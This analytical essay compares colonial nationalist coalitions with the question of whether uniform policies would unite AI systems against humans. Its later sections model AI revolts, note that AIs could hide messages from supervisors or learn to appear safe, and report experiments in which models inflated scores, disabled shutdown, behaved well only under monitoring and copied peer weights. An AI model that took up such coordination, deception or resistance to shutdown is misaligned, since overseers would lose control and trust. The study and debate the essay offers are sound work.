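Lawrence's *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* shows that foreign rule had not united people in the French empire behind independence in 1945. Ho Chi Minh had just declared Vietnam independent, but political leaders in Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion wanted their territories to become French departments. Many African leaders wanted the rights of French citizens without giving up their own cultures, and Algerians disagreed about whether to leave France at all.

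Lawrence argues that people began to demand independence when and where France refused to treat them as political equals. Where France granted political rights, calls for independence remained muted. In terms of the promotion experiments, colonial subjects first tried to join the higher group, then sought independence after they found that group closed to them.

A refusal of this kind can bring reformers and separatists together. While equality still seems possible, reformers have reason to avoid separatists, who might frighten the government into withdrawing its offer. Once the government has refused, reformers have much less to lose by working with separatists.

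But exclusion alone did not produce mass protest. In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18*, a discussion of Lawrence's book, McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues (2015) report her finding that nationalist protest broke out in nine of the eleven French colonies that foreign forces occupied during the Second World War, and in none of the 21 that stayed under French control. Lawrence also compiled a monthly record of nationalist events in Morocco from 1934 to 1956, and found more of them when French authority was disrupted. As late as November 1942, French administrators there wrote that Moroccans were more sincerely attached to France than ever, but mass demonstrations began a little over a year later.

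Paul MacDonald objected that the territories that gained equality were small and had long been French. Harris Mylonas added that France might have chosen people who were unlikely to want independence anyway. Lawrence's best answer is Senegal, where France gave citizenship to some residents but not others, and where she could follow the same population as it gained and lost rights. This answers much of their objection, but only for one colony.

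### Repression and the rules inside a movement

Colonial governments usually responded to these movements with arrests and force. *Out-Group Conflict, In-Group Unity?* (2012) is the most direct study of whether repression unites a movement. McLauchlin and Pearlman compared four episodes of repression against the Kurdish movement in Iraq and the Palestinian national movement, and asked how each movement had made decisions and distributed power before the repression began.

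They concluded that repression amplifies whatever trend already exists. Suppose five factions run a movement through a council, and the government jails half its members. If the factions are satisfied with how the council divides power, they will probably fill the empty seats and cooperate more closely. If two of them already think they have too few seats, the arrests give them a chance to demand more or to leave.

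Like Simmel's threshold, this argument allows repression to either unite or divide a movement. Its advantage is that researchers can look for dissatisfaction in a movement's records from before the repression. But four episodes from two movements illustrate the argument without testing it well, and researchers who know that a movement later split may find earlier dissatisfaction more easily.

Algeria is another case to compare with the theory. In 1944 Ferhat Abbas, a moderate who wanted an Algerian republic linked to France, founded an organisation that followers of the more radical Messali Hadj also joined. In May 1945 a nationalist demonstration at Sétif turned violent, and 103 Europeans died over the next few days. French troops and settlers then killed many more Algerians. Estimates range from about 1,000 to 45,000, and most French historians accept about 6,000.

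The government arrested Abbas and broke up his organisation, although he had not supported the violence. Shared repression did not bring his camp and Messali's closer, and the two men went on to lead separate parties. William Quandt notes in McAllister, Bakke and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 16* (2018) that many of Abbas's followers believed Messali had deliberately started the violence. The leaders had disagreed about Algeria's relationship with France before Sétif, so the split fits McLauchlin and Pearlman's argument.

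### Hindus and Muslims in India

British rule in India treated Hindus and Muslims differently in at least one important way. From 1909, Muslims elected some representatives through separate electorates, in which only Muslims could vote. The Muslim League wanted to keep them, while the Indian National Congress, which was mostly Hindu but claimed to speak for all Indians, had opposed them.

At Lucknow in December 1916, the Indian National Congress and the Muslim League made a bargain. Congress accepted separate electorates and guaranteed Muslims a third of the elected Indian seats in the central legislature, which was more than their share of the population. The League joined Congress in demanding self-government, so Congress could now tell the British that Muslims wanted it too. Muhammad Ali Jinnah, who belonged to both organisations, helped negotiate the pact. The two sides probably found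 it easier to agree on dividing the seats because the legislature had so little power.

British repression soon gave Hindus and Muslims the same grievance. The Rowlatt Act of March 1919 allowed the government to imprison suspects without trial, and the two communities protested against it together. In early April a Hindu religious leader, Swami Shraddhanand, addressed a congregation in Delhi's main mosque. On 13 April troops in Amritsar fired on an unarmed crowd of Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs, killing 379 people by the official count.

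Hindus and Muslims cooperated most closely during the Khilafat campaign, in which Indian Muslims pressed Britain to preserve the position of the Ottoman sultan, whom many regarded as caliph. Mohandas Gandhi supported the campaign and combined it with a boycott of British institutions in pursuit of self-rule. The alliance brought Khilafat leaders millions of Hindu supporters for a cause that mattered little to Hindus, and brought Gandhi a Muslim following that helped him win control of Congress.

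The alliance was vulnerable because each side had joined for a different reason. In August 1921 Muslim tenants in Malabar, in the south-west, revolted against the British and against mostly Hindu landlords, and some rebels killed Hindus or forced them to convert. After a crowd killed 22 policemen in February 1922, Gandhi dismayed many Khilafat leaders by calling off mass civil disobedience. In 1924 Turkey itself abolished the caliphate, and the campaign no longer had a purpose. Riots between Hindus and Muslims became more common, although the British still ruled both.

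As Britain gradually gave elected Indians more power, how that power was divided mattered more. After the 1937 provincial elections, Congress would not share office with the League in the United Provinces unless the League's members there gave up their separate party. Jinnah, who had left Congress in 1920, used this as evidence that a Hindu majority would not share power after the British left. In 1940 the League demanded independent states for Muslims.

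In 1946, both parties briefly accepted a British plan for one country with a weak central government. The League withdrew after Jawaharlal Nehru, the president of Congress, suggested that his party would not be bound by the plan's details. Thousands died in riots in Calcutta that August, and at least several hundred thousand people died in the partition the following year.

The historian Ayesha Jalal argued in *The Sole Spokesman* (1985) that Jinnah used the demand for Pakistan mainly to bargain for an equal share of power in a united India. Others think he wanted a separate state. Either way, he did not trust the majority's promises without a guarantee. Separate electorates probably also made an agreement harder to reach, because politicians could win office by appealing only to voters of their own religion.

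### Algeria's single front

The National Liberation Front (FLN) tried to avoid this kind of bargaining by refusing to have partners. Younger nationalists founded it in 1954 out of frustration with both Messali and Abbas. It admitted people from the older parties only if they renounced their previous allegiances. According to Quandt, all but one of the earlier organisations eventually dissolved.

Abbas joined the FLN openly in 1956. This gave him a place in the movement most likely to govern Algeria, and gave the FLN a well-known moderate who could represent it abroad. He led its provisional government from 1958 to 1961. French repression brought in less prominent people. Quandt describes the Battle of Algiers in 1956 and 1957 as a military defeat for the FLN, but also as the time when many bystanders realised they had to choose a side and supported the movement.

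Messali refused to dissolve his movement and founded the rival Algerian National Movement, or MNA. The MNA and the FLN competed for recruits and money from the same people, including Algerian workers in France, where their feud killed about 4,000 people. In May 1957 FLN fighters killed about 300 villagers near Melouza, whom they accused of supporting the MNA. Mohammed Bellounis, an MNA commander who had gone to war against French rule, then accepted French weapons to fight the FLN because it had become the more immediate danger to his men.

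By about 1958 the FLN had defeated or absorbed its rivals, but its own leaders were still competing. After France agreed to a ceasefire in March 1962, they met in Tripoli that spring but could not agree on who should govern. The provisional government had negotiated the peace. Ahmed Ben Bella, who had spent more than five years in French prisons, had the support of Colonel Houari Boumédiène, whose army in Tunisia and Morocco was still largely intact. The guerrilla commanders inside Algeria had taken much heavier losses and were divided.

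Algeria became independent in July. Boumédiène's army then fought some of the guerrillas on its way to Algiers, and perhaps a thousand people died. Civilians protested that seven years of war were enough. Ben Bella took power in September, and Boumédiène overthrew him in 1965. The FLN's victory over the MNA had given Algerians one organisation, but it hadn't settled who would lead it.

### ZANU and ZAPU

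In Rhodesia, a British colony under white minority rule, the main nationalist movement split before the war for independence. In 1963, critics of Joshua Nkomo's leadership of the Zimbabwe African People's Union (ZAPU) left to found the Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU). Supporters of the two parties fought each other in the townships until the government banned both parties in 1964.

The government detained leaders of both parties for about ten years, but this nearly uniform treatment did not reunite them. Each party built its own army abroad, ZAPU with Soviet weapons and ZANU with Chinese help. ZANU came to recruit mostly Shona speakers and ZAPU mostly Ndebele speakers, partly because the armies operated in different regions. ZAPU had begun with leaders from both communities, so the rivalry helped create the ethnic division.

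Neighbouring African governments provided the bases and pressed the parties to unite. A joint army formed in 1975 broke down the next year when its members fought each other in the training camps. In October 1976 the parties formed the Patriotic Front to negotiate together, but kept their armies separate. Both parties kept their bases and gained a stronger claim to speak for the country.

The front broke up after the parties reached a settlement in December 1979, when ZANU decided to run in the coming election without ZAPU. ZANU won 57 of the 80 seats chosen by Black voters, and ZAPU won 20. Robert Mugabe, ZANU's leader, brought Nkomo into his government but dismissed him in February 1982 after announcing that weapons had been found on ZAPU's properties.

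ZAPU's fighters had a reason to hide weapons if they doubted ZANU's promises, and ZANU could see those weapons as preparation for a coup. Some of ZAPU's former soldiers deserted the new national army and took up arms, and South Africa supported a few of them. In January 1983 Mugabe's government sent the Fifth Brigade, a unit trained by North Korea, into Matabeleland, where most of ZAPU's supporters lived. The brigade killed mostly civilians, and estimates of the dead go up to 20,000. In 1987 Nkomo agreed to merge ZAPU into the ruling party, which was more a surrender than a revival of the Patriotic Front.

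In Angola, three movements fought Portugal but hardly formed a front. Each had its own regional base and foreign supporters. In January 1975 they agreed with Portugal to share a transitional government, but they were at war with one another before independence that November. The fighting continued, with interruptions, until 2002.

### Why allies stop trusting each other

Suppose two movements agree that after independence the larger will hold 60 government posts and the smaller 40. The smaller movement could probably secure 20 by leaving the front while it still has an army. If it stays and its partner breaks the agreement, it gets none. Staying is the better choice only if the larger movement is more likely than not to keep its word.

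While the colonial ruler is strong, the larger movement needs the smaller one and has a good reason to keep its promises. Once the ruler is leaving, the larger movement no longer needs the help, and nobody else can enforce the agreement. The smaller movement's trust may then fall below one half even if its partner has done nothing wrong.

Christia argues in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) that armed groups want a coalition large enough to win but small enough to leave each of them a good share of power. A weaker partner would often rather change sides and prolong the war than win beside an ally that could turn on it afterwards. Christia expects groups to change sides more often when they are about equally strong, because a small gain or loss can then change who is likely to win.

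Christia studied Afghanistan and Bosnia closely and tested the argument on 53 civil wars with more than two sides. In the wars she describes, alliances shifted on average about once every three years, and 46 percent of the original warring parties split internally. In Afghanistan, the Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum was first an ally of the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud and then his enemy.

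Ethnicity and religion changed little during these wars, so they can't easily explain why alliances changed so often. Christia thinks leaders choose allies for their strength and then justify the choice by pointing to something the groups have in common. The frequent changes are good evidence against a simple ethnic explanation, but weaker evidence that relative power is the main cause, since foreign support and personal quarrels can change just as quickly.

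Krause (2017), in *Rebel Power*, applies similar reasoning to national movements. He argues that nationalist groups cooperate to win a state while competing to lead it. The strongest group wants to win soon, while it is in a position to rule. A weaker group may use violence to delay a settlement until it has improved its position. One member of the Kurdish movement told him that some people in one party would oppose an independent Kurdistan if the rival party's leader announced it.

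Krause studied 40 groups in 44 campaigns by the Algerian, Irish, Palestinian and Zionist movements. He counts a group as dominant if it is more than three times as strong as any rival, judging by membership, money and popular support. Movements with a dominant group achieved statehood in 40 percent of their campaigns, and those without one never did. Challengers escalated violence in 52 percent of cases and leading groups in 24 percent.

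Krause concludes that alliances between groups of similar strength do little better than open division. His evidence is thin, because his data include only three periods of unity: Algeria in 1944–45 and 1951, and the Palestinians in 1974. A third of the united movements had some success, presumably one of these three.

In McAllister and colleagues' 2018 roundtable, Lawrence and other contributors also argue that Krause pays too little attention to the ruling power. Morocco won independence when its movement was most fragmented, because France wanted to concentrate on keeping Algeria. A ruler can also cause fragmentation by buying off some groups and repressing others. And Lawrence points out that rivals may disagree about more than who should lead, as Abbas and Messali did.

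Krause replies that groups changed their behaviour as their strength changed, even when their ideology and leaders stayed the same. Between 1965 and 1970, two Palestinian organisations, Fatah and the movement that became the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, swapped positions on whether to escalate or restrain violence. This is persuasive evidence that rank affects how groups behave, but it doesn't address the Moroccan case, where the outcome depended mostly on what France wanted.

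### Fronts that held

Allies have less reason to fear each other if they want different things. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front destroyed a rival Eritrean organisation but allied with the Tigrayan People's Liberation Front against the same Ethiopian government. Krause explains that the other Eritreans were competing to rule Eritrea, whereas the Tigrayans wanted to overthrow the government of Ethiopia. The alliance lasted through victory in 1991. The Tigrayans then led Ethiopia, and Eritrea became independent in 1993. But the two governments fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people.

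Partners can also share in the success of one organisation. South Africa's Communist Party supported the African National Congress (ANC) against apartheid and stayed allied with it after the ANC won power in 1994. Many communists were also ANC members and entered parliament or government through it, so they did not depend on a separate party for a share of power. The ANC was also by far the stronger partner, which is the kind of imbalance Krause's theory favours. Three decades later, the Communist Party decided to run its own candidates in local elections.

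In Malaya, the partners agreed on much of the division before the British left. The main Malay party and a Chinese party ran together in Kuala Lumpur's 1952 municipal election, and an Indian party joined them later. Their Alliance won 51 of the 52 elected seats in the national legislature in 1955, two years before independence. Its leaders accepted a special position for Malays in return for easier citizenship for Chinese and Indian residents.

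The political scientist Donald Horowitz emphasised that these parties needed each other's voters in mixed constituencies. The larger party therefore still had a reason to keep its promises after independence, unlike the larger partner in the example of the 100 posts. Deadly riots in 1969 badly shook the arrangement, and it became more favourable to Malays, but the Alliance and the broader coalition that replaced it governed until 2018.

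The Alliance's success had little to do with uniform mistreatment. The British were fighting a mostly Chinese communist insurgency and had resettled hundreds of thousands of rural Chinese under guard while negotiating independence with the Alliance's leaders.

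## The argument that blanket policies would unite AI systems

The leaders of Malaya's Alliance could negotiate with Britain, win elections and hold office, so they had a lot to lose by taking up arms. AI systems can't gain anything for themselves through the law. This could give them a common reason to act against humans, even if they want very different things. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems have goals that differ from people's and from one another's.
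2. A rule burdens all of them, whatever they do.
3. Each could pursue its goals better without the rule.
4. The systems can recognise this and coordinate.
5. They therefore side with one another against humans.

The first four steps don't require an AI system to feel anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It can't discover any after its owner shuts it down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown whether or not it can feel resentment. A system that cares only about finishing its current task would not have this reason, because it loses nothing if its owner retires it afterwards.

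Grievance could matter at the last step, where the systems face the collective action problem. Some favoured students in Cason and Mui's experiments apparently resisted out of disapproval, at a cost to themselves. Unless AI systems have something like resentment, incentives alone have to overcome the problem. Supporters of the argument who rely on resentment therefore have to show that AI systems have something like it.

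### What counts as a blanket policy

A blanket policy is a rule that applies to all AI systems, whatever their maker, abilities or behaviour. The clearest existing example is property law. As Salib and Goldstein explain, AI systems have no legal rights or duties and belong to whoever creates them, like other software. Owners may copy, modify, restrict or delete them at will. The law gives the most capable AI system no more protection than a spellchecker, though nobody designed it to oppress AI.

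AI systems also can't make enforceable contracts or own property, however well they behave. If someone promises a system computing time in return for a vaccine design, they can take the design and withhold the computing time. Even if they provide it, the system's owner can seize it.

A statute declaring that no AI system can be a legal person would change little of this in practice, but it would make the rule explicit and harder to reverse. Like the crier's announcement in the market square, it would also show every system that can read the news that the others were in the same position.

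Companies also retire their models routinely. Salib and Goldstein cite a January 2026 notice in which OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT. One company's decision about four models isn't a blanket policy, and a model withdrawn from a product isn't necessarily deleted. Still, software companies generally replace old versions with better ones, so good behaviour may delay a model's retirement but probably can't prevent it.

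Developers could treat retired models differently without any change in the law. Suppose one company deletes them, while another promises to permanently store their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The second company's models would have less to lose from retirement, though perhaps not much less, because a stored model can't do anything until somebody runs it again. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar problem with a law against deletion, since a company could obey it while giving nearly all its computers to a newer model. Storing weights costs little, though, so a promise to do it is more believable than a promise of computing time.

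### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs. The AIs in their model are future systems of roughly human ability that can plan strategically and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people did not intend. They consider today's systems too weak to compete with humans.

Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack includes anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, so that the other can't recover and strike back.

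| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | AIs get 1,000, humans get 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | AIs get 3,000, humans get 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for AIs in either case, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Peace would have given them 3,000 each.

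The game depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other reasonable assumptions would produce a different game, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. The game shows what would follow from these incentives, but we don't know whether future AI systems will face them.

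The law contributes to the conflict in two ways. First, penalties can't deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down, just as they can't deter a villager whom an army may shell whether or not he obeys. Second, a system that resists one company can expect the police, the courts and the government to help that company. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the system may see all of humanity as a threat, which would explain why its dispute with one company could become a conflict with humans in general.

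### Rights as a remedy

The simplest response is to give AIs a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans could still make AIs work for them, but AIs that obeyed would get 1,500 instead of nothing, leaving humans with 3,500. AIs would then do better by obeying than by fighting, which gets them 1,000.

But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide when humans exploited obedient AIs. AIs would need more than 1,000 of that to prefer obedience, leaving humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring AIs. AIs might also doubt the promise, because humans give something up with every protection and could later withdraw it.

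Salib and Goldstein instead recommend that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. A treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to exchange a vaccine design for computing time, and both sides would gain from many such trades.

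In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein ignore the possibility that players value later trades less, and say that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades. But with their numbers, this holds only for a very patient player. A player who values each trade at less than 99.94 percent of the one before can never reach 5,000. This condition is easier to meet when trade is frequent. With one trade a day, a player could value the future about 20 percent less each year and trade would still be worthwhile.

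Even then, peace requires trust. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that trades gets 6,000 if the other also trades, but nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades and 1,000 if the other also attacks. Trade is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to trade. If lasting trade were worth 10,000, a chance above one in six that the other side would trade would be enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome, and argue that granting AIs rights would help convince them that humans meant to cooperate.

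The remedy also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI better than humans at every task might still pay them to maintain its servers if doing the work itself would use scarce computer chips. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve. They also accept that rights could make some AIs rich and powerful enough to stop needing humans, so they suggest legal limits on how AIs can increase their power.

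These limits become enforceable because AIs now have something to lose. A court could fine a system that broke the law or ban it from certain trades, with smaller penalties for smaller offences. Every eligible system could have the same rights, so the remedy doesn't require people to treat some AIs better than others.

### One AI or many

The game can't show whether blanket policies would unite AI systems, because it assumes they are united from the start. Salib and Goldstein defend treating them as one player because copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker. They also think the first human-level system might discourage investment in others. Neither reason applies if several companies build systems with different goals.

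Suppose ten AI systems are considering a revolt that will succeed only if all ten join. Success is worth 10 to each. A system that obeys will run for four more months, which it values at 4, while a system that joins a failed revolt loses everything. One of the ten thinks each of the others has a 90 percent chance of joining and keeping the plan secret.

If the other nine choose independently, the chance that they all stick to the plan is about 39 percent. Joining is then worth 3.9 on average, slightly less than obeying. But if the nine are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance is 90 percent and joining is worth 9 on average. Copies can therefore make a revolt much more likely even when the rules and rewards stay the same.

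Now suppose people can't tell which systems took part in a failed revolt, so they let all ten run for the four months. A system no longer loses anything by joining, so it is better off joining whenever the plan has any chance of success. In Cason and Mui's laboratory game, hiding who had resisted also made resistance much more common.

The promise of four months has to be believable too. If the system thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep the promise, obeying is worth 2 months, less than the 3.9 from joining the revolt. Enforceable contracts would make such promises more believable, so the remedy for conflict with a single AI could also help people keep different AIs from uniting.

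The example leaves out free riding, because the revolt needs all ten systems. If six were enough, the systems would have the same free-riding problem as the households in the village tax example.

### Why systems with different goals might still ally

AI systems with different goals could still form an alliance. The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* criticises the idea that people could stay safe by playing superintelligent AIs against one another. It suggests several ways the systems might come to trust each other. Better reasoners may reason more alike, which would let each predict what the others will do. They might inspect one another's code, then agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of all their goals. Or they might hide messages in ordinary text, where their human supervisors couldn't detect them.

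The essay argues more generally that rivals who communicate well with each other can unite against a group that tries to divide them. For example, a tribe might try to exploit the rivalry between two colonial powers that hate each other more than they hate the tribe. But the powers meet each other more often than they meet the tribe, and understand each other better, so they can discover the tribe's plan, make each other better offers and divide its territory. Humans might be in the tribe's position if AIs could negotiate among themselves much faster than with people.

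This strengthens the claim that AIs could coordinate but weakens the claim that blanket policies would cause them to. The colonial powers cooperate because both can gain from the tribe, which has not oppressed either of them. If AIs could reach agreements this easily, they might also do so under rules that treated them differently, and a favoured system would ask for a larger share.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks a civil war between AIs and humans would most likely start because existing states systematically enslaved AI systems, giving the AIs a powerful incentive to rebel. The two sides might then resemble two ethnic groups in one country. He suggests that AIs could begin with strikes, pool resources for research, adopt voting rules and eventually create a tax-funded police force.

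The comparison with ethnic groups assumes much of what the argument needs to prove, since groups that shared a legal status often took decades to act together, if they ever did. Goldstein argues that his analysis applies equally to a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents and a union of different AIs, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. I think this underestimates the difference, because identical agents may start with the agreement that different AIs would have to negotiate and enforce.

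### Objections and replies

Systems owned by rival companies may not be able to check one another's intentions. Each company has good reason to keep its models' weights secret, so a system might have to trust another's promise not to report a plan. Owners could also use a reliable method for checking on their own models, so progress in making AIs transparent to one another could make them more transparent to people.

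Supporters of the argument can reply that very advanced AIs might understand each other far better than people could understand them using tools. But this reply applies to superintelligent systems, while Salib and Goldstein's game applies to systems of roughly human ability. A system that could easily defeat humanity might not need allies, and a system that does need them might not be able to tell what they intend. Anyone who combines the two arguments has to explain why the same systems would both need allies and be able to verify their intentions.

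Many AIs might also prefer that humans stay in charge. A comment on *A Common-Sense Case* argues that partly aligned AIs, whose goals overlap with people's, would form a coalition with humans against the others. This seems plausible for systems that would lose something they value if humans lost. However, Salib and Goldstein expect companies to replace even partly aligned systems, because a model whose goals overlap 80 percent with its owner's is more valuable than one whose goals overlap 40 percent. A system can therefore share many of our goals and still expect us to shut it down. Property and contracts would give it a more secure stake in the existing order.

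Copies of one model are harder to divide. Two copies of the prime-finding AI have the same goal, and it doesn't matter to that goal which of them achieves it. A reward for one copy is useful only if it leads to more primes, and punishing one copy may not deter the other. Their unity comes from their shared goal rather than from oppression, so people could abolish every blanket policy without dividing them.

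A uniform rule can also be fair. A blanket policy could require every AI system to take a safety test but shut down only those that failed. AI systems might not care about fairness the way the England fans in Portugal did, but they would still have an incentive to pass.

However, the test has to distinguish systems that are safe from those that only appear safe. Otherwise, all systems would have an interest in learning to appear safe, and a rule meant to reward good conduct would also reward successful deception.

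### Four ways to treat AI systems

We can compare the rules by keeping the average treatment the same. Suppose again that each system values a successful revolt at 10 and each month of operation at 1. Obedient systems run for four months on average under every rule, but under the graded rules, half of them run for seven months and half for one.

| Rule | Obedient systems run for | Failed rebels run for | Joining pays if the chance of success is |
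| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, depends on conduct | 4 months | 0 months | above 40% |
| Uniform, regardless of conduct | 4 months | 4 months | above 0% |
| Graded, depends on conduct | 7 months or 1 month | 0 months | above 70% for favoured systems, above 10% for the rest |
| Graded, regardless of conduct | 7 months or 1 month | 7 months or 1 month | above 0% |

The largest difference is between rules that depend on conduct and rules that don't. Letting some systems run for seven months doesn't keep them loyal if they will get the seven months even after joining a failed revolt. They would stay out only if their terms were better than anything the revolt could offer. If favoured systems ran for 12 months, for example, they would want the revolt to fail, like the favoured group in Weingast's game.

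If a revolt needs every system, grading works best when it depends on conduct, because favoured systems will join only if the chance of success is above 70 percent. But if the less favoured half could succeed alone, the same policy, though intended to divide AIs, would be more dangerous than a uniform one, because those systems would have very little to lose and would need only a 10 percent chance of success.

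The argument about blanket policies is strongest when all the systems are treated the same regardless of conduct, because all of them would gain from a successful revolt and obedience would protect none of them. But a system would still need reason to think that the others would join. Even here, "above 0%" is a limiting case, because planning a revolt would take resources that a system could use for its own goals.

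The table also treats all systems as equally dangerous, which they won't be. People have good reason to place tighter restrictions on a system that can attack computer networks than on one that corrects spelling. Grading restrictions by risk in this way would not need to serve any strategy of dividing AI systems.

Deliberately dividing AIs is harder to justify. If some systems can suffer or have interests that matter morally, people would be giving innocent ones worse lives to make the others more loyal. Colonial officials used similar reasoning when they set free people of colour against the enslaved. Salib and Goldstein point out that philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status and scientists disagree about how consciousness arises. A government that sorted AIs by usefulness could therefore, without knowing it, deny protection to the ones that needed it most.

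## What AI systems have done for one another so far

The argument that blanket policies would unite AI systems is mainly about future systems, but current ones already help each other in ways nobody asked for. In experiments, models have broken rules to save other models from shutdown. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into another company's servers.

Whether this help supports the argument depends on why the models gave it. If they were loyal to AI as a class, they should do more for an AI than for a human in the same position, whereas models reacting to bad treatment should behave differently when people treat them well. Some of the help may have a more ordinary cause, such as training that rewards teamwork.

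### Protecting another model from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from six companies, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight showed peer-preservation, meaning they acted against their instructions to save another model from shutdown.

Each test gave a model an ordinary office task that threatened another AI agent. In one, the model had to grade a year of financial results. These showed steady losses, so the company's rules required a C, which would trigger the other agent's shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which were too poor to pass. In two more, the model managed files, including the agent's weights, on a server that was about to close.

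Nobody told the model to protect the agent. The prompt told it only how well the two had worked together before, summarised as a trust score out of 10. A cooperative agent had a score of 9.5, one with a mixed record had 5.2, and an uncooperative one had 2.1.

The models inflated scores, disabled shutdown, obeyed only when they expected monitoring, or copied a peer's weights to another server. They did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 percent. The two Claude models sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. This still interferes with human control, but people can see it.

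The effect of past cooperation looks more like returning a favour than class loyalty, because an uncooperative AI is equally a member of the class. It also doesn't look like a reaction to bad treatment, since in most scenarios nobody had mistreated or threatened the model doing the work. Models resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present, which is closer to what the argument predicts, but a peer's presence could affect a model in many ways besides giving it an ally.

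### Whether a human colleague gets the same protection

Later in 2026, other researchers repeated some of these tests with five of the eight models, running each combination of model, scenario and peer 50 times. In most scenarios, the models again did more for cooperative peers, but the exact rates were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different figures for Gemini 3 Flash when it reran its own unchanged tests, so Google may have altered the model in the meantime.

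The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, and kept the record of past cooperation the same. They tested four models and found no significant difference between how often the models misbehaved for the human and for the AI.

This is the most direct evidence against class loyalty, but it is not very precise. With 50 runs on each side and a misbehaviour rate of about half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points or more, so a moderate preference for AIs could have gone unnoticed. Losing a job is also different from being shut down, and no model had to choose between saving an AI and saving a human, which would be a harder test of loyalty.

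In a replication with five Qwen3.5 models, the larger ones generally protected peers less. If models protected peers because they had worked out that AIs share an interest, we would expect more capable models to do it more. Letting a model reason for longer increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were disobeying instructions. Kimi K2.5 mentioned the conflict and gave a justification in 99 percent of its runs with misbehaviour. Another AI model classified the runs, so the figure depends on how accurately it did so.

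Ordinary training may change the form of the behaviour more than its frequency. The replicators tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three training stages, and its combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed, going from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1 percent. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, which would have looked like a large improvement in a safety test that measured nothing else, but the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent.

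### Copies and AI-written text

In the example of ten systems considering a revolt, copies of one model always made the same choice, which made a revolt far more attractive. Real copies seem less dependable. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four models played a repeated public goods game. Players could keep their points or put them into a common pool, which grew and was then split equally among everyone. Some models were told they were playing against another AI agent, and others that they were playing against themselves.

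When told they were playing against themselves, models with selfish instructions tended to contribute more, while models instructed to pursue the common good tended to contribute less. If the models had reasoned that a copy would make the same choice as they did, contributions should have risen in both cases. The models may also have doubted what the researchers told them.

Models seem to favour AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, scientific papers and films using descriptions written by either a human or an AI. The models picked the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human raters did. But the models were not told who had written each description, so they may have chosen on style alone.

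Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better models were at recognising their own writing, the more favourably they rated it. This is a preference for their own work, not for AI in general. If a model screens job applications, such a bias could hurt people who write their own, but it isn't solidarity, because it requires no sacrifice from the model.

### Repetitive work and political attitudes

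None of these studies varied how people treated the models. Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) did so in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, which covers 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. The researchers varied four conditions independently:

- The manager either accepted the work quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
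- The four workers received equal pay, or unequal pay based on performance, on a coin flip, or on a rule that gave a human-operated system more.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- The model heard nothing about consequences, or heard that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

Afterwards the models answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive, rejected work rated the system as less legitimate, and the clearest change was greater agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Of the three models, only Sonnet also expressed more support for unions, redistribution, and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.

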